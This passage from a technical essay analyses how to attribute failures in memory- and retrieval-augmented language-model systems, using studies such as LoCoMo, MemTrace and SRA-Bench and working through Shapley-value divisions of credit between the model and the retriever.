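The comparison between retrieval and storage depends heavily on the keyword retriever, whose weak results make retrieval look more important. Without it, the retriever averages differ by only 3.8 points (73.4% and 77.2%), while the storage averages differ by 7.8 points, from 71.7% for summaries to 79.5% for raw chunks. Storage then matters about twice as much as retrieval. The paper also puts the effect of storage at 3–8 points, but its results for keyword search vary by 13.3 points across storage methods.

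The study used a single answering model, so it can't show how much a different model would have improved the results. Retrieval precision had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy across the nine combinations of storage and retrieval, but a high correlation was almost guaranteed because nothing else varied.

Yuan and colleagues also counted information lost in storage as a retrieval failure. With the hybrid retriever, retrieval failures rose from 11.4% for raw chunks to 15.1% for extracted facts and 18.2% for summaries. Some of this increase probably comes from details that the facts and summaries left out, which no retriever could have recovered. *When Retrieval Fails Before It Begins* describes a similar problem in agents that delete old memories to save space and lose information needed to answer later questions.

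*WhenLoss* (Yu, Lin and Wu, 2026) separates storage loss from retrieval loss by adding a run in which the model receives everything in the store. The drop in score when the model receives the full store instead of the gold evidence measures the loss in storage, and the further drop when it receives only the retrieved items measures the loss in retrieval. With a store of 5,000 tokens for conversations averaging 121,000, four of six existing systems clearly lost more in storage. Summaries written by a language model lost 9 points in storage and 6 in retrieval. With a store of 20,000 tokens, the same method lost 2 points in storage and 8 in retrieval. The main bottleneck can therefore change with the size of the store.

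The "ignored" label is even less informative about the model. Its rate rose from 6.6% with the hybrid retriever to 24.8% with keyword search, although the same model answered the questions. When a retriever returns nothing useful, the correct response is that the information is missing, which is also the correct response without memories. The response is then labeled "ignored" because it hasn't changed, even though the model had no useful memories to draw on.

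Labelling errors affect the smaller category, utilisation, most. People checked the causes of 200 failures and attributed 39 to utilisation, but the grader had labelled 16 of those as retrieval failures. It also labelled seven retrieval failures as utilisation failures, so its total for utilisation was too low by about a fifth. Utilisation would still be the smaller category after correcting for this.

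Wrong reference answers, by contrast, can inflate the measured rate of utilisation failures. If a model uses the right memory and answers correctly, a wrong reference can cause the answer to be scored as a utilisation failure. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) found errors in 99 of the benchmark's 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. This is about as large as the measured utilisation failure rate of 4–8%, so the true failure rate could be well below that range.

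### Why other studies blame the model

Other tests have found high failure rates even when models were given the right material. In τ-Knowledge, the best model in the main comparison solved only 39.7% of tasks with the gold documents. Given gold evidence, Yu and colleagues' models gave the expected answer to 53% of questions on one set of conversations and 61% on LoCoMo itself. Those two figures understate what the models could do, because an answer counted as correct only if it contained the exact reference text.

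These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues because the tasks differ. Most LoCoMo questions ask for something that a person said, so a model that has the right passage has little left to do. If we ignore lucky successes, the system with raw chunks and the hybrid retriever had enough information for about 88.6% of questions. It answered 81.1% of all questions correctly, or about 92% of those for which it had enough information. In the bank tasks, the agent also has to apply several rules together and make many tool calls.

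When the retrieved material contains enough information, the model answers correctly almost as often with keyword search (59.2/64.7) as with the hybrid (92%), but keyword search retrieves enough information for fewer questions. By the success identity, a perfect retriever would raise accuracy by about 32 points over keyword search and about 10 over the hybrid. If the model instead always used sufficient material correctly, accuracy would rise by about 5 points with keyword search and 8 with the hybrid. Retrieval is clearly the larger problem with keyword search, while retrieval and context use are problems of similar size with the hybrid.

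*MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about conversational memory, that systems fail mainly because they don't use evidence they could have found. In a sample of 300 questions, a simple embedding search found the right session for 279. The memory system under test had failed on 220 of those, about ten times the 21 questions for which the search missed the session. Across 13 systems, the share of failures among the 279 questions ranged from 69% to 88%.

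But Long and colleagues used a separate search to decide whether the evidence was reachable. That search shows that a retriever could have found the right session, but not that the tested system gave its model the right passage. When they supplied the gold evidence directly, every system answered 80–84% of these failed questions correctly. Under the procedure for single failures, those results point first to a problem with the material the model received. The evaluator would then have to inspect what each system supplied to decide whether any of it was sufficient.

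When a passage never reached the model, Yuan and colleagues would count the error as a retrieval failure. Long and colleagues count it as a failure of use if a simple search could have found the session containing the passage. Their opposite conclusions therefore come partly from classifying the same errors differently.

*IRB* (2026), an automatically generated benchmark of factual questions, also identifies the retriever as the bottleneck, because systems did much better when retrieval succeeded than when it failed. This comparison has the selection problem described earlier.

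### Dividing a difference between two systems

To compare the importance of the model and the retriever, an evaluator has to vary both. The results from SRA-Bench, Su and colleagues' benchmark of skill retrieval, allow this. The table gives average success rates in percent for two models, each using either the top skill from a keyword search or the gold skills:

| | Keyword search | Gold skills |
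|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.3 | 67.2 |

Moving from the worst combination to the best adds 34.5 points. If we change the model first, it adds 21.6 points and the gold skills then add 12.9. If we supply the gold skills first, they add 11.8 points and the model then adds 22.7. Both orders are equally valid, so we can average them:

model = (21.6 + 22.7)/2 = 22.15 points

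retrieval = (12.9 + 11.8)/2 = 12.35 points

This average is the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. For any number of components, the share of component *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

*n* is the number of components, *S* is a set of components that have already changed, and *v* is the score with those changes. The sum covers every *S* that does not contain *i*. The fraction with factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. With two components, this fraction is always one half.

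*Compositional RL* (2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components receive equal shares, a component that never changes the result receives nothing, and the shares remain consistent when results are combined. For example, the shares for the average of two tests are the averages of the shares for each test.

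### What the model's share contains

The division gives the model 64% of the improvement, but this does not mean that Qwen is much better at using skills. With no skills at all, Llama scored 29.8% and Qwen scored 50.8%, so Qwen was already 21.0 points ahead. Subtracting each model's no-skill score leaves only the gains from skills:

| | Gain with keyword search | Gain with gold skills | Recovered share |
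|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 14.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 16.4 | 0.21 |

Dividing these gains in the same way attributes 1.15 points to the model and 12.35 to retrieval. Nearly all of the 22.15 points originally attributed to the model came from prior ability. Keyword search also gave both models almost the same share of the possible benefit, about a fifth.

The averages don't show that retrieved skills sometimes lowered scores. On the logic tasks, the top skill from the keyword search lowered Qwen's score from 75.9% to 70.5%, while the gold skills raised it to 86.6%. A better retriever would help on these tasks by both avoiding the loss from bad skills and adding the gain from good ones.

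*Which Memory Operation Drives Recovery?* reports that prior ability had a similar influence in agents that learn from experience. When the tasks switched from programming to mathematics, the agents' recovery depended mainly on how good the underlying model was at mathematics, whichever parts of the memory system were adapting. If the experiment had not also tested agents with no memory, an evaluator might have credited the memory system with that recovery.

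### How the alternatives affect the shares

Shapley values divide the effect of a particular change, so the shares depend on which alternatives are compared. Replacing Qwen3-32B with the much larger Qwen3-235B raises the success rate from 54.3% to 56.2% with keyword search and from 67.2% to 67.5% with gold skills. For this pair of models, the model's share is 1.1 points and retrieval's is 12.1. The model's part of the total falls from 64% to 8%, although the retriever and the tasks are the same.

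Retrieval's share also depends on which better alternative the existing retrieval is compared with. A developer cannot install gold skills but can rerank the keyword results with a language model. Reranking raised Llama's score to 39.4% and Qwen's to 61.8%. When reranking replaces gold skills in the comparison, retrieval's share falls from 12.35 points to 7.1, and the model's share is 22.0 points.

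Even that division does not fully separate retrieval from generation, because Su and colleagues had each model rerank its own candidates. Replacing Llama with Qwen therefore also replaced part of the retriever. An evaluator can separate them by using the same reranking model in both rows.

The shares can also hide how the components interact. Consider two kinds of failing task, each with a fault in the material and a fault in the model:

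| | No repair | Better material only | Better model only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both repairs are necessary | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Either repair is enough | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The Shapley value gives each component half the credit in both rows, but the developer has to make both repairs in one row and only the easier one in the other. The four results should therefore always appear beside the shares. In the SRA-Bench comparison, gold skills helped Qwen only 1.1 points more than Llama, so the order made little difference.

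Larger systems need many more runs, since each additional component doubles the number of combinations. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) swaps an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules in every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components. With an 8-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, adding tool use raised performance by 17.7 points on average, while adding planning lowered it by 2.9. Adding memory lowered performance by 1.6 points on HotpotQA but raised it by 1.5 on a set of mathematics problems.

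A negative share means that the component lowers performance on average, though it may still help in some combinations. On the mathematics problems, the agent scored 24% with all five components and 43% with the best three. Adding memory to those three lowered the score only to 42%, so planning probably caused most of the loss.
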